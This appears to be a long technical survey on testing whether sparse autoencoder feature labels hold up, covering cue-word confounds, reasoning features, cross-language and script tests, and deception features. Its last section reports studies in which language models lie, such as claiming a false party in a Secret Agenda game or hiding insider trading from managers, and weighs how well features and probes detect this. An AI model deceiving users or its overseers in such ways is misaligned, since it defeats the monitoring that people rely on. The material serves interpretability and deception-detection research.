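A true backtracking feature fires on every passage with backtracking (the top row), and a feature for the word "wait" fires on every passage containing that word (the left column). They differ on only 12 of the 200 passages, so the word feature would get an F1 of 0.94 if it were scored as a backtracking feature. To tell the two apart, researchers have to find or write more texts for the two nearly empty cells, which are backtracking without "wait" and "wait" without backtracking.

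### Contrasts for code errors

Templeton and colleagues checked this by hand for the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They began with a short Python function for adding two numbers, in which a variable was misspelled as "rihgt". The feature fired on the misspelling, but many labels would fit that result, so they tried further examples.

| Test | Result | Label it counts against |
|---|---|---|
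| Similar bugs in C and Scheme | Fires | Errors in Python |
| Typing errors in English prose | Silent | Spelling mistakes |
| Division by zero and invalid inputs | Fires | Spelling mistakes in code |

These are good contrasts because each rival label predicts the opposite result. But other labels are possible, such as "surprising code". A function that spells the variable "rihgt" throughout would test that label, because the name is just as odd but the code works. Some of the feature's top examples also contain names that refer to a failure, such as "thisFunctionCrashes". These names may cause some of its activity, but they can't explain why it fires on "rihgt".

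Another feature, for addition, distinguishes even more similar cases. It fires on the function name "bar" when the code defines "bar" to add numbers, but not when it defines "bar" to multiply them. It also fires when "bar" calls another function that adds, but not when "bar" calls one that multiplies, so it doesn't depend on a plus sign in the definition of "bar".

### Candidate features for reasoning

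Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied this kind of test to a much broader concept, reasoning. Like earlier researchers, they found candidate features by comparing activations on reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, with activations on other text. They took 1,000 texts from each of three sources: traces for hard mathematics problems, traces for general questions, and ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection. They cut each text to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in it.

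They ranked the features by Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (mean on reasoning − mean on ordinary text) / s

s² = ((n_R − 1) s_R² + (n_O − 1) s_O²) / (n_R + n_O − 2)

Here n_R and n_O are the numbers of reasoning and ordinary texts, and s_R and s_O are the standard deviations of the feature's activation on each set. If the mean activations are 6 and 2 and s is 5, d is 0.8. Ma and colleagues kept the 100 highest-ranked features in nearly every configuration (a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking method).

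Many of these candidates were mediocre detectors to begin with. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the 100 features that Ma and colleagues chose for their high AUCs averaged an AUC of only 0.667, where guessing would give 0.5. The short texts may be part of the reason, because 64 tokens is only a few sentences and some excerpts may contain little reasoning.

### Inserting the cue words

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly in the reasoning data. They then inserted three of these tokens, two two-token phrases or one three-token phrase into ordinary text. They tried eight methods, such as putting the tokens at the start or scattering them throughout. For each method, they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones, and they classified the feature by the largest d.

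They called a feature "token-driven" if d was at least 0.8, "partially token-driven" if d was from 0.5 to 0.8, and "weakly token-driven" if d was from 0.2 to 0.5. They called it "context-dependent" if d was below 0.2 or the difference wasn't statistically significant. The table shows how many features were in each class for four configurations.

| Model and reasoning data | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
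|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27, mathematics | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 2B, general questions | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

In Ma and colleagues' 14 main configurations, between 45 and 90 percent of candidate features responded to the inserted tokens. The range is 43 to 96 percent when the additional models and ranking methods are included, although the paper reports 45 to 90 percent across 22 configurations.

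The headline figure combines large and small effects. If activations follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means that an altered text has a higher activation than an unaltered one 71 percent of the time. For a d of 0.2, this falls to 56 percent, barely better than chance. Even the small effects are unlikely to be due to luck, because with 500 texts in each group the standard error of d is only about 0.06. But the comparison with unaltered text doesn't separate the effect of these particular words from the effect of interrupting a text with any three words. Inserting random tokens would have helped to do that.

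A higher activation also isn't necessarily as high as the one that reasoning produces. Ma and colleagues give the activations for layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B on the mathematics data:

| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary, with inserted tokens | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

They conclude that the inserted tokens raise activation to the level seen on reasoning text. The tokens close 94 percent of the gap in mean activation but only 36 percent of the gap in the median, so the conclusion is nearly true of the mean but not of the median. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the mean. For a typical candidate in this configuration, the cue words seem to explain part of the response to reasoning text, but not all. Inserting tokens had a larger effect in most of the other main configurations.

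### Counterexamples from a language model

The context-dependent features could still be responding to a style or sentence pattern that a few inserted words don't reproduce. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these features per configuration with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini saw the feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that activated it, and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample, five of each per round:

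- **False positives** are texts without reasoning that fit the proposed pattern. One counted if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning texts.
- **False negatives** are paraphrases of activating reasoning texts that preserve the reasoning but change the wording. One counted if the activation stayed below 5 percent of that maximum.

For a feature with a maximum activation of 1,000, a false positive must activate it above 500 and a false negative must keep it below 50. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three valid counterexamples of each kind. It then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature. None of the 248 features in the main experiments passed.

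One of these features fires on a step-by-step multiplication of 63 by 400. Gemini also got it to fire strongly on a text about packing china, in which the writer wraps the plates "separately" and the cups "individually". Another feature fires on a worked problem about Jane, who has 7 stickers and gives away 4. It didn't fire on a paraphrase with the same subtraction but without phrases like "I need to".

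### How strict was the test?

Ma and colleagues define a reasoning feature strictly. It has to fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, not fire on phrases that merely sound like reasoning, and keep firing under any paraphrase that preserves the reasoning. A feature for one kind of reasoning, or for reasoning in the first person, would not meet this definition. Rejecting such a feature is fair if its name is just "reasoning", but a narrower name might fit it.

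Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. The text about packing china is a plan, and Wang and colleagues count planning as a form of reasoning. In another supposed false positive, the writer looks up the recommended tyre pressure and tries to work out which tyre is low. Some of the paraphrases lose the reasoning, including one that only asserts that ethical risks in AI are greatest during data collection. In these cases, Gemini may have mislabelled the text. The sticker paraphrase is better evidence because it keeps the calculation.

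Gemini's descriptions suggest that many of these features follow a pattern. According to the descriptions, several detect first-person planning, with phrases such as "First, I need to". So the main fault may be that "reasoning" is too broad a name.

Gemini was searching for failures, so three false positives show that a feature can fire strongly without its concept, but not how often this happens in ordinary text. A feature could have a precision of 99 percent and still fail this test. The counterexamples weren't hard to find, though. Of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, three quarters took no more than two. Running the same procedure on a feature with a well-supported name, such as the Arabic-script one, would show whether any feature can pass.

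A separate result suggests that the candidates depend on the style of the dataset. In Gemma 3, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for the mathematics traces were also in the top 100 for the general questions. If most of the candidates tracked reasoning in general, the two lists should overlap more.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. They leave open the possibility that a feature responds to both a cue and the reasoning, or that the model spreads information about reasoning over many features.

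### Why sparsity may favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect cue features. They write the model's activity on a reasoning trace as

h = a·v + b·g

where v is the direction of a cue that all the traces share, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The term b·g is the rest of the reasoning, which varies from trace to trace and is spread at random over many other directions. Suppose the autoencoder has one feature for each direction. With a sparsity penalty of λ, the best activation for a direction of strength x is

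z = max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

with the sign of x restored afterwards. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every direction and removes the weak ones entirely.

For example, suppose the cue and the varied content have the same overall strength, 1, and the content is spread over 100 directions. Its typical strength in each direction is 0.1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. If λ is 0.6, the cue activates at 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A content direction exceeds 0.3 only about 0.3 percent of the time, so nearly all the content disappears. This isn't feature absorption, because no more specific feature takes over.

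The argument depends on the assumption that a cue is the only thing reasoning traces share. If they also shared a direction for reasoning itself, the same formula would preserve it. So the calculation explains how a sparse autoencoder could learn a "wait" feature instead of a reasoning feature, but it isn't evidence that models have no direction for reasoning. Ma and colleagues present it as a simplified motivation for their experiments.

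### Removing the cue words

Wang and colleagues followed up this work with an autoencoder that learned from the model's average activity over passages of 32 to 512 tokens instead of from single tokens. They had a language model write 500 passages for each of five types of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. They chose a feature for each type using 400 of the passages and set its threshold so that it fired on at most 5 percent of ordinary documents.

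For each of the remaining 100 passages, the language model wrote one version with the same type of reasoning but no cue words, and another with the cue words but without the reasoning. When the cue words were missing, the feature from one passage-based autoencoder still detected 66 percent of the backtracking passages. The features from two token-based autoencoders detected under 5 percent, which is no better than chance because the threshold allowed them to fire on up to 5 percent of ordinary documents.

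This supports Ma and colleagues' suspicion about token-based features, but it also shows that a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that tracks backtracking even when its usual words are absent. The test with only cue words is less convincing, because Wang and colleagues chose words that had activated the token-based features, and the passage-based features may have responded to other cues.

The combined score averages the share of passages the feature detects when the concept is present without its cue words and the share it ignores when only the cue words are present. A feature that never fires therefore scores 50 percent. The two token-based autoencoders scored below that baseline, at 46.6 and 25.9 percent. Three versions of a passage-based design scored between 59 and 64 percent, which is better but still leaves many errors.

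Emotion features have the same problem, since one that fires on "I am furious" may be responding to anger or to the word "furious". *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 192 short stories that convey an emotion without naming it, each paired with a neutral version. In one, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes distinguished emotions in an earlier set of such stories with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99, so the models represented something beyond emotion words. But the researchers trained these probes to find the difference, so the result doesn't show that any sparse autoencoder feature tracks it. The emotional stories also contain more words like "died" than the neutral ones, so a simple sentiment word list could partly separate them.

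Some sparse autoencoder features have continued to pass tests after the test texts were paraphrased. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) describes a search for features for five personality traits, repeated after a language model had reworded all 500 pairs of texts for each trait. The selected features still passed the original thresholds, but these were easy to pass. The conscientiousness feature fired on 349 of the 500 texts with the trait and 20 of the 500 without it. The openness feature fired on 208 and 113, which gives it a sensitivity of 42 percent and a false-alarm rate of 23 percent. This is weak support for its name.

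### Pairs that differ in one attribute

A minimal pair is two inputs that are as similar as possible except for the concept. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) used minimal pairs in which changing one word makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. They looked for features that fired more strongly on the ungrammatical versions, across 13 types of grammatical rule and six models. They found candidates, but no feature worked for every type of rule. Switching off the candidates often affected the model's predictions for the grammatical sentences too, so the candidates didn't seem specific to errors.

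Comparing two sentences that differ by one word controls for topic and style, but the feature may respond to that word rather than to the concept. Combining pairs can solve this. For example, "The cat sleeps" and "The cats sleep" are grammatical, whereas "The cat sleep" and "The cats sleeps" are not. Each form of the noun and verb occurs once in each group, so a feature that responds to just one of these forms can't separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

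Images can be changed more directly, because an editing program can alter one attribute and leave most of the picture as it was. Klotz and colleagues made 2,933 usable pairs of bird pictures that differ in an attribute, such as whether the breast is solid or spotted, and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which one picture has a type of object removed. They had already used ordinary annotated pictures to match groups of features to the attributes, so they could test whether those groups responded to the edits.

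For each pair, a group scores +1 if the edit switches it on, −1 if it switches it off, and 0 if nothing changes. The overall score is the average for the added attribute's group minus the average for the removed attribute's group. Suppose in 100 edits from solid to spotted, the "spotted" group switches on 60 times and off 5 times, for an average of 0.55. If the "solid" group switches off 50 times and on 10 times, its average is −0.40, and the overall score is 0.95. A group that is always on or always off never changes, so it adds 0 to the overall score.

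Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero on this test, as expected. Among trained ones, a good match on ordinary pictures didn't guarantee a good response to edits. Klotz and colleagues found that for TopK autoencoders on the bird pictures, the match improved up to 2,048 features, while the score on edited pairs peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. Some of the better matches therefore probably reflect attributes or backgrounds that tend to occur together. For the everyday scenes, the correlation between the two scores was near zero for groups of features and negative for single features.

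The pairs also need checking. An image classifier had approved 2,504 of the edited scenes, but people rejected 903 of them, mostly because part of the object was still there. In a blind check of bird pictures that the classifier hadn't flagged, people rejected 10.7 percent. Written counterexamples need the same check, because a text about packing china is useful as a false positive only if readers agree that it contains no reasoning.

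## Does the match hold in other datasets, languages and scripts?

A feature can match its name in one collection of text and not in another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the first clear warning about this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They found that a single neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, could seem to have a different meaning in each dataset.

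### Three meanings for one neuron

BERT adds a special token to the start of every sentence, and researchers often use the model's activity on that token to summarize the sentence. In the final layer, this summary is a list of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as a neuron and read the ten sentences on which it was highest.

In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meanings of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with dates and described events, such as an air battle in 1940 and plans for a football stadium. In novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had seen only one of these collections would have had good reason to name the neuron after the pattern they found there.

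To see how common this was, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from these three collections and a larger sample of Wikipedia. Two annotators judged whether each set of ten sentences shared a pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
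| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a convincing description doesn't distinguish one of BERT's neurons from a random direction, which is a mix of neurons with arbitrary weights that there is no particular reason to expect to match a concept. The patterns also changed with the data, with each neuron having an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

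Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so their top sentences differ. BERT also represents similar sentences similarly, so the ten sentences that lie furthest in any direction often resemble each other. Finally, people see patterns readily, and some do so more than others.

They distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics:

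- **Global:** sentences about mathematics become more common along some direction, wherever you start.
- **Dataset-level:** this happens only in the region that one collection occupies.
- **Local:** sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads to more of them.

To look for global directions, the researchers split each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of the pairings of a neuron with a word, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairings showed a steady trend in all four collections. Most of those trends went the same way in all four, whereas unrelated trends would do so only one time in eight. BERT therefore seems to have some global directions, but a trend in one collection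 does not reliably predict trends in the others.

### How far this applies to sparse autoencoder features

Any collection of text has ten sentences that activate a neuron most, even if the collection has nothing to do with the neuron's function. A sparse autoencoder feature can fail to activate on any text in a collection, which makes a second, spurious meaning harder to assign. But the feature's label may still depend on the data. Paulo and colleagues found that the share of features that rarely activate depends on the collection of text. Their results also suggested that an autoencoder with 131,000 features had learned more features specific to particular datasets than one with 16,000.

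*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest counterpart to the BERT neurons. It studies dense features, which fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, some of these features form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. In one text, one member of a pair fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features fired on healthcare and a press conference, respectively.

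Sun and colleagues steered the model toward one feature or the other in each pair and had a language model judge which feature's examples the output resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best to steering, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. These features may track the current topic, whatever it is, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out that they track a general property that people find hard to name. In either case, a label based on one text would be wrong for the next.

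With sparser features, a more common problem is probably that the name is too broad. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model can answer a question (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, 2025). They chose features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard set of passages with questions, then tested them on four other datasets. The best features were right about 80 percent of the time on SQuAD. Several also did well on equations, where a problem is unanswerable if a variable has no value, but they did badly on yes-or-no questions.

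An earlier layer had good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and a set of questions about celebrities, but the search on SQuAD hadn't picked them. A name like "unanswerable question" would therefore have been too broad for the features the search picked. Testing on more data of the same kind wouldn't have revealed this. Peng and colleagues recommend testing on new data in which the supposed mechanism still applies but likely shortcuts no longer work.

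### Other languages

Translation is a convenient test because it keeps the meaning but replaces nearly all the words. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed this test on one sentence. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" that separated English sentences containing the phrase "living room" from others with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French.

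The researchers then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature fired more strongly on the English phrase than on any translation and didn't fire at all on the French one, so "Living rooms, mainly in English" would be a better name.

Features for toxic language seem to carry over better. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports only moderate declines in performance when a toxicity detector is trained on English instead of the language it is tested on. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), features chosen on English text worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially badly in Amharic. Results were better with a larger model. So a label often holds to different degrees in different languages.

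Languages can differ in script as well as vocabulary. To separate the two, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, 2026) converted text in Hindi and other languages into Latin letters, then compared the features most selective for the original and romanised versions of each language. The overlap (intersection over union) was typically below 0.3. A feature named "Hindi" may therefore respond only to Hindi in its usual script.

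Verma and colleagues chose features that fire mostly on one language, so their result doesn't show that features for topics depend on script. The romanised text also came from an automatic converter, so the models had probably seen little text like it.

### One language in two scripts

Serbian is a better test, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one exactly into the other. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used this to change the script while keeping the language, wording and meaning the same. Karne's earlier study of 30 sentences, *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), found that changing the script altered the set of active features slightly less than paraphrasing did, but it didn't test whether the features' labels were right.

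The later study used 300 sentences from news, children's books and travel guides, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Claude wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected. Karne ran the sentences through Gemma 3 27B and counted a feature as firing if it was active on the last token. The table gives the average overlap between the features active on two versions of a sentence.

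| What differs between the two texts | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Script (Serbian Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

If each text activates 22 features, about the average Karne reports for one layer, then two texts with an overlap of 0.39 share about 12 features, and two with an overlap of 0.13 share about five. This is good evidence that many features respond to something about a text's meaning and not just to its words or letters.

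For each sentence, Karne then tested the labels of features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The test used only machine-written labels that described content, such as "political leaders", not spelling or grammar. If such a label is right and the sentence contains the concept, the feature should also fire on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often it didn't, in an early layer and a late one.

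| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features did not fire on 94 to 96 percent of unrelated sentences, so they weren't just firing on everything. But they failed to fire on Serbian sentences about four times as often as on English paraphrases. The "political leaders" feature, for example, fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about Hu encouraging developing countries, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version.

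### How much of the gap is real?

The selection makes English and Russian look better than Serbian. A feature entered the test only if it had already fired on an English version and a Russian version, but it did not have to fire on a Serbian one. The other English and Russian versions were therefore rewordings of texts that the feature had already fired on.

Suppose a group of features fires on a given meaning 70 percent of the time in every language, independently of the other languages. Once a feature has fired on a sentence in one language, it also fires on 90 percent of paraphrases in that language. If you keep only the cases in which a feature fired in both English and Russian, the features will miss 10 percent of paraphrases in those two languages but 30 percent of Serbian sentences, even though they were equally good at all three languages before the selection.

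Karne therefore treats the size of the gap between Serbian and the other languages as an upper bound. It would help show how much of the gap comes from the way features were selected if researchers chose features that fire in Russian and Serbian, then counted how often those features fail to fire in English.

The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is stronger evidence, because the selection used neither script. At layer 53, features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95 percent confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). The ratio was almost the same with labels from another language model, and 1.33 in a late layer of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The two versions have the same meaning, so the difference must come from how the model processes the script.

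Karne suggests that features work less well on forms of text that are rarer in training. Serbian makes up less than 0.3 percent of web pages, compared with 40 to 45 percent for English, and most Serbian text online is in Latin script. This fits the order of the miss rates, but Karne didn't examine Gemma's training data. Serbian also takes more tokens per word in Cyrillic than in Latin script, which could contribute to the higher miss rate in Cyrillic.

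The miss rates don't directly measure how often a feature fails to activate on the concept in its label. Karne read 60 of the misses. The label at least partly described the feature's top examples in 92 percent of them, but the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58 percent of the missed sentences. In the other cases, the label didn't fit the English sentence either, so going by the label, the feature should not have activated on the Serbian version, and it didn't. Karne also checked only the last token, so a feature counted as a miss may have activated earlier in the sentence.

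A related feature may also fire in place of the missing one, much as in absorption. Karne raised this possibility but didn't test it. Even if this happens, the original feature's label is still too broad.

### Stating the range

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers specify which inputs they want to explain and the scope of their claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists claiming generality from a single data distribution as a common pattern to check for. Feature labels are usually too short to include such limits. In the collection where 101 features share the label "plural nouns", some annotators added notes such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages", but only 70 of the 722 labeled features have such a note, according to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*.

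A label should therefore list the sources, kinds of text, languages and scripts on which someone checked it. For example, a fuller label might read "political leaders, in English and Russian news; less reliable in Serbian, especially in Cyrillic; not tested on conversations or other languages". The label should separate inputs on which the feature failed from inputs that nobody tried, because a user might otherwise assume that the feature was tested and worked wherever there is no warning.

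Researchers should also report results separately for each kind of input. Suppose a feature misses 7.3 percent of cases in English and 34.6 percent in Serbian Cyrillic, and nine tenths of the test cases are in English and the rest in Serbian Cyrillic. Its overall sensitivity is 90 percent, and someone using it on Serbian Cyrillic could not tell from that figure that it misses about a third of the cases there.

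Karne suggests that automated labeling draw its top examples from several languages and flag features that respond inconsistently to texts with the same meaning. Neither change has been tested yet. The first could produce more accurate labels, but only if the feature fires often enough in those languages to supply examples. The second would also catch features that don't fire in some languages, because it starts from those texts rather than from the feature's activations.

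## Does a deception feature fire when the model deceives, or when deception is discussed?

A label such as "political leaders" describes something in a text, so a reader can check it. "Deception" can also describe what the model is doing. Someone who monitors a model with a "deception" feature wants it to fire when the model deceives a user, even in a conversation about train times, and not to fire when the model honestly explains how a scam works. A feature can do well on texts about deception and still fail in both of these cases.

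Templeton and colleagues raised this problem when they reported features for deception, secrecy and treachery in Claude 3 Sonnet. They distinguished between "knowing about lies", being able to lie, and lying in practice. A model needs to know about lies even to summarise a detective novel.

### Where the labels come from

The texts that most strongly activate these features are mostly about other people's conduct. Those for "treacherous turns" include complaints about companies that add advertising once they dominate a market, and a warning that a prosecutor may break a promise. Those for "biding time" include what look like lines of film dialogue about revenge. The text used to train the autoencoders contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with users, so the labels are based on examples in which Claude's assistant role never appears.

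One experiment by Templeton and colleagues started instead from a false statement by the model. They asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and it replied as if it had. Among the features active just before the reply, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Forcing that feature to a high value made Claude reveal the word. Someone searching the labels for "deception" would have missed this feature. But Claude may only have been playing along with an impossible request, so this is a weak example of a lie.

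### A test with four kinds of case

A "topic feature" fires when the text is about deception, and an "act feature" fires when the model deceives. To tell them apart, researchers need examples where the model discusses deception without deceiving, and examples of the reverse. Suppose a model works as a sales assistant, and its instructions state that a phone's battery lasts four hours. If a customer asks how long the battery lasts and the model deliberately overstates it, the model is deceiving without discussing deception.

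| Case | Added to the instructions | Reply | Topic feature | Act feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honesty | Nothing | "Four hours." | Silent | Silent |
| Honest talk about deception | "A rival shop lied to its customers about this." | "Four hours. The other shop lied." | Fires | Silent |
| Scripted lie | "Deceive the customer about the battery." | "Ten hours." | Fires | Fires |
| Spontaneous lie | "You will lose your job if you miss this sale." | "Ten hours." | Silent | Fires |

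A common shortcut is to compare a feature's activation on scripted lies with its activation on ordinary honest responses. A feature that fires when the model deceives passes this test, but so does one that fires when deception is discussed, or one that responds only to instructions to deceive. To tell them apart, researchers need to test the feature on spontaneous lies and on honest discussion of deception.

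With firing rates for all four cases, one can estimate how much each factor matters:

effect of deceiving = ½ [(scripted lie − honest talk) + (spontaneous lie − ordinary honesty)]

effect of the topic = ½ [(honest talk − ordinary honesty) + (scripted lie − spontaneous lie)]

Suppose a feature fires on 2 percent of ordinary honest replies, 88 percent of honest replies about deception, 94 percent of scripted lies and 8 percent of spontaneous lies. Deceiving raises the firing rate by 6 percentage points, while the topic of deception raises it by 86. Researchers who tested only scripted lies and ordinary honest replies would report a sensitivity of 94 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, even though the feature misses 92 percent of spontaneous lies.

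The test also needs cases where someone other than the model deceives. For example, a customer might claim to have bought the phone yesterday when the receipt is two years old. A feature that fires in such cases may represent lying by anyone in the conversation, much as the "afraid" direction from Sofroniew and colleagues responds to a user's danger. Researchers should therefore record activations separately for the user's words and the model's reply.

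### False alarms on honest replies

Much of the evidence on honest talk about deception comes from probes trained on examples of honest and deceptive behaviour. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) found that two such probes gave false alarms when a model honestly recited, translated or role-played a deceptive line. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a general deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, as well as a truthful answer about whether Boeing had known of a software problem before its planes crashed.

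These probes had a better chance of detecting deception than most sparse autoencoder features, because they learned from examples of the behaviour. Their failures show that deception features need to be tested on honest discussion of deception, though they don't prove that any particular feature will fail.

The way researchers choose features can also make it impossible to separate discussion from behaviour. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave Qwen3-4B prompts such as "The word is xhf2l1jk, and it needs to stay hidden", then had a user ask for the word. They traced the influence of words like "hidden" and "private" on the model's features, and kept the features that were related to secrecy or concealment and changed the reply when steered. They called these 112 features deception features.

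Every prompt in this design mentions secrecy and asks the model to keep a secret. The two most influential features are labeled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", which could describe the prompt as well as the reply. Refusing to reveal a password also isn't necessarily deceptive, although it meets Lim and colleagues' definition, which covers withholding information on instruction. A useful control would be a prompt that says the word was hidden in yesterday's puzzle and is now public. A feature for the topic of secrecy should still fire on it, while a feature for withholding information should not.

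### The Secret Agenda game

A more direct approach is to get a model to lie and see whether features named after deception fire. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) does this with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. The rules forbid lying, but no one enforces them. The model reads a transcript of five invented rounds and takes its turn in the sixth. It plays the Fascist Leader and wins if the others elect it president. Two players ask it outright which party it belongs to.

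The answer "Liberal" contradicts the model's instructions, so it's easy to tell when a reply is false. All 38 models lied at least once. The number of trials ranged from 2 to 30 per model, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10.

DeLeeuw and colleagues' conclusion that deception features rarely activate when models lie in the game rests mainly on one model. They had autoencoders for only three of the models they studied, Gemma 2 and two sizes of Llama, and the activation results they describe for the game come from Gemma 2. With the larger Llama, they steered features instead, and it continued to lie.

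The features came from a search of machine-written labels for words like "deception" and "falsehood". Four features were inactive in most of the lies: "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". A feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

This is a reason to distrust the labels, but it's hard to know how strong a reason. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't state the threshold for firing, the number of lies they checked or the share on which each feature fired. If a feature doesn't fire on any of ten lies, it could still fire on about a quarter of such lies (at 95 percent confidence). In an appendix, they describe two of the four inactive features as "consistently flagged". This may only mean that the keyword search kept finding them, but it could also mean that the features fired.

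The choice of features matters too. A lie in a party game isn't misinformation in the news, so we should expect the feature with that label to be inactive, as it was. The other three labels fit a candidate's false speech much better.

The interpretation also depends on which tokens they checked. The game's instructions discuss deception at length, so even a topic feature, which fires when deception is discussed, should fire somewhere in the prompt. If the "deception and betrayal" feature didn't fire anywhere in the prompt or reply, its label seems wrong even as a description of a topic. If they checked only the reply, the result would be consistent with a topic feature, because a player who is lying about their party talks about honesty and trust.

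The secrecy feature's success is similarly ambiguous. The game is about secret roles, so the feature might fire just as often when the model tells the truth. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how often it fired on honest replies.

They also found that the four features did not activate on some examples of an AI stockbroker hiding insider trading from its managers. Those lies came from an earlier experiment with GPT-4, and Gemma 2 was only reading them. The features therefore failed a test of recognising deception in a text.

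Even if no named feature had activated on any lie, the model could still represent lying in some other way. The relevant feature might have a different name, as in the experiment with the forgotten word. Several features might each carry part of the information, or the autoencoder might have failed to capture it. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could distinguish a lying model from an honest one when both gave the same denial of a hidden goal, with an AUC of 0.995.

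### What the unlabeled features separated

DeLeeuw and colleagues contrast the silent features with a second experiment, in which they ignored the labels. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts meant to elicit insider trading. They sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found a trade without making it, or refused. They then looked for the features whose average activation differed most between trading and refusing.

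The two groups separated clearly in plots of the feature activations. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that unlabeled activations, taken together, can help detect behaviour that the labeled features miss.

However, trading and refusing differ in more than honesty. A model can make an illegal trade without lying about it, and a refusal may contain no trading instructions. The features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions", "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". These features would probably also separate a legal trade from a refusal to make one.

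The two experiments also differed in how easily a feature could appear to detect deception. The game tested whether a handful of features matched the names they already had, while in the trading experiment the researchers could pick the best of about 65,000 features after seeing the responses. They don't report testing their choices on new prompts. A fairer comparison would apply both methods to the same lies, with honest replies about the same trades as controls.

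### Why the choice of tokens matters

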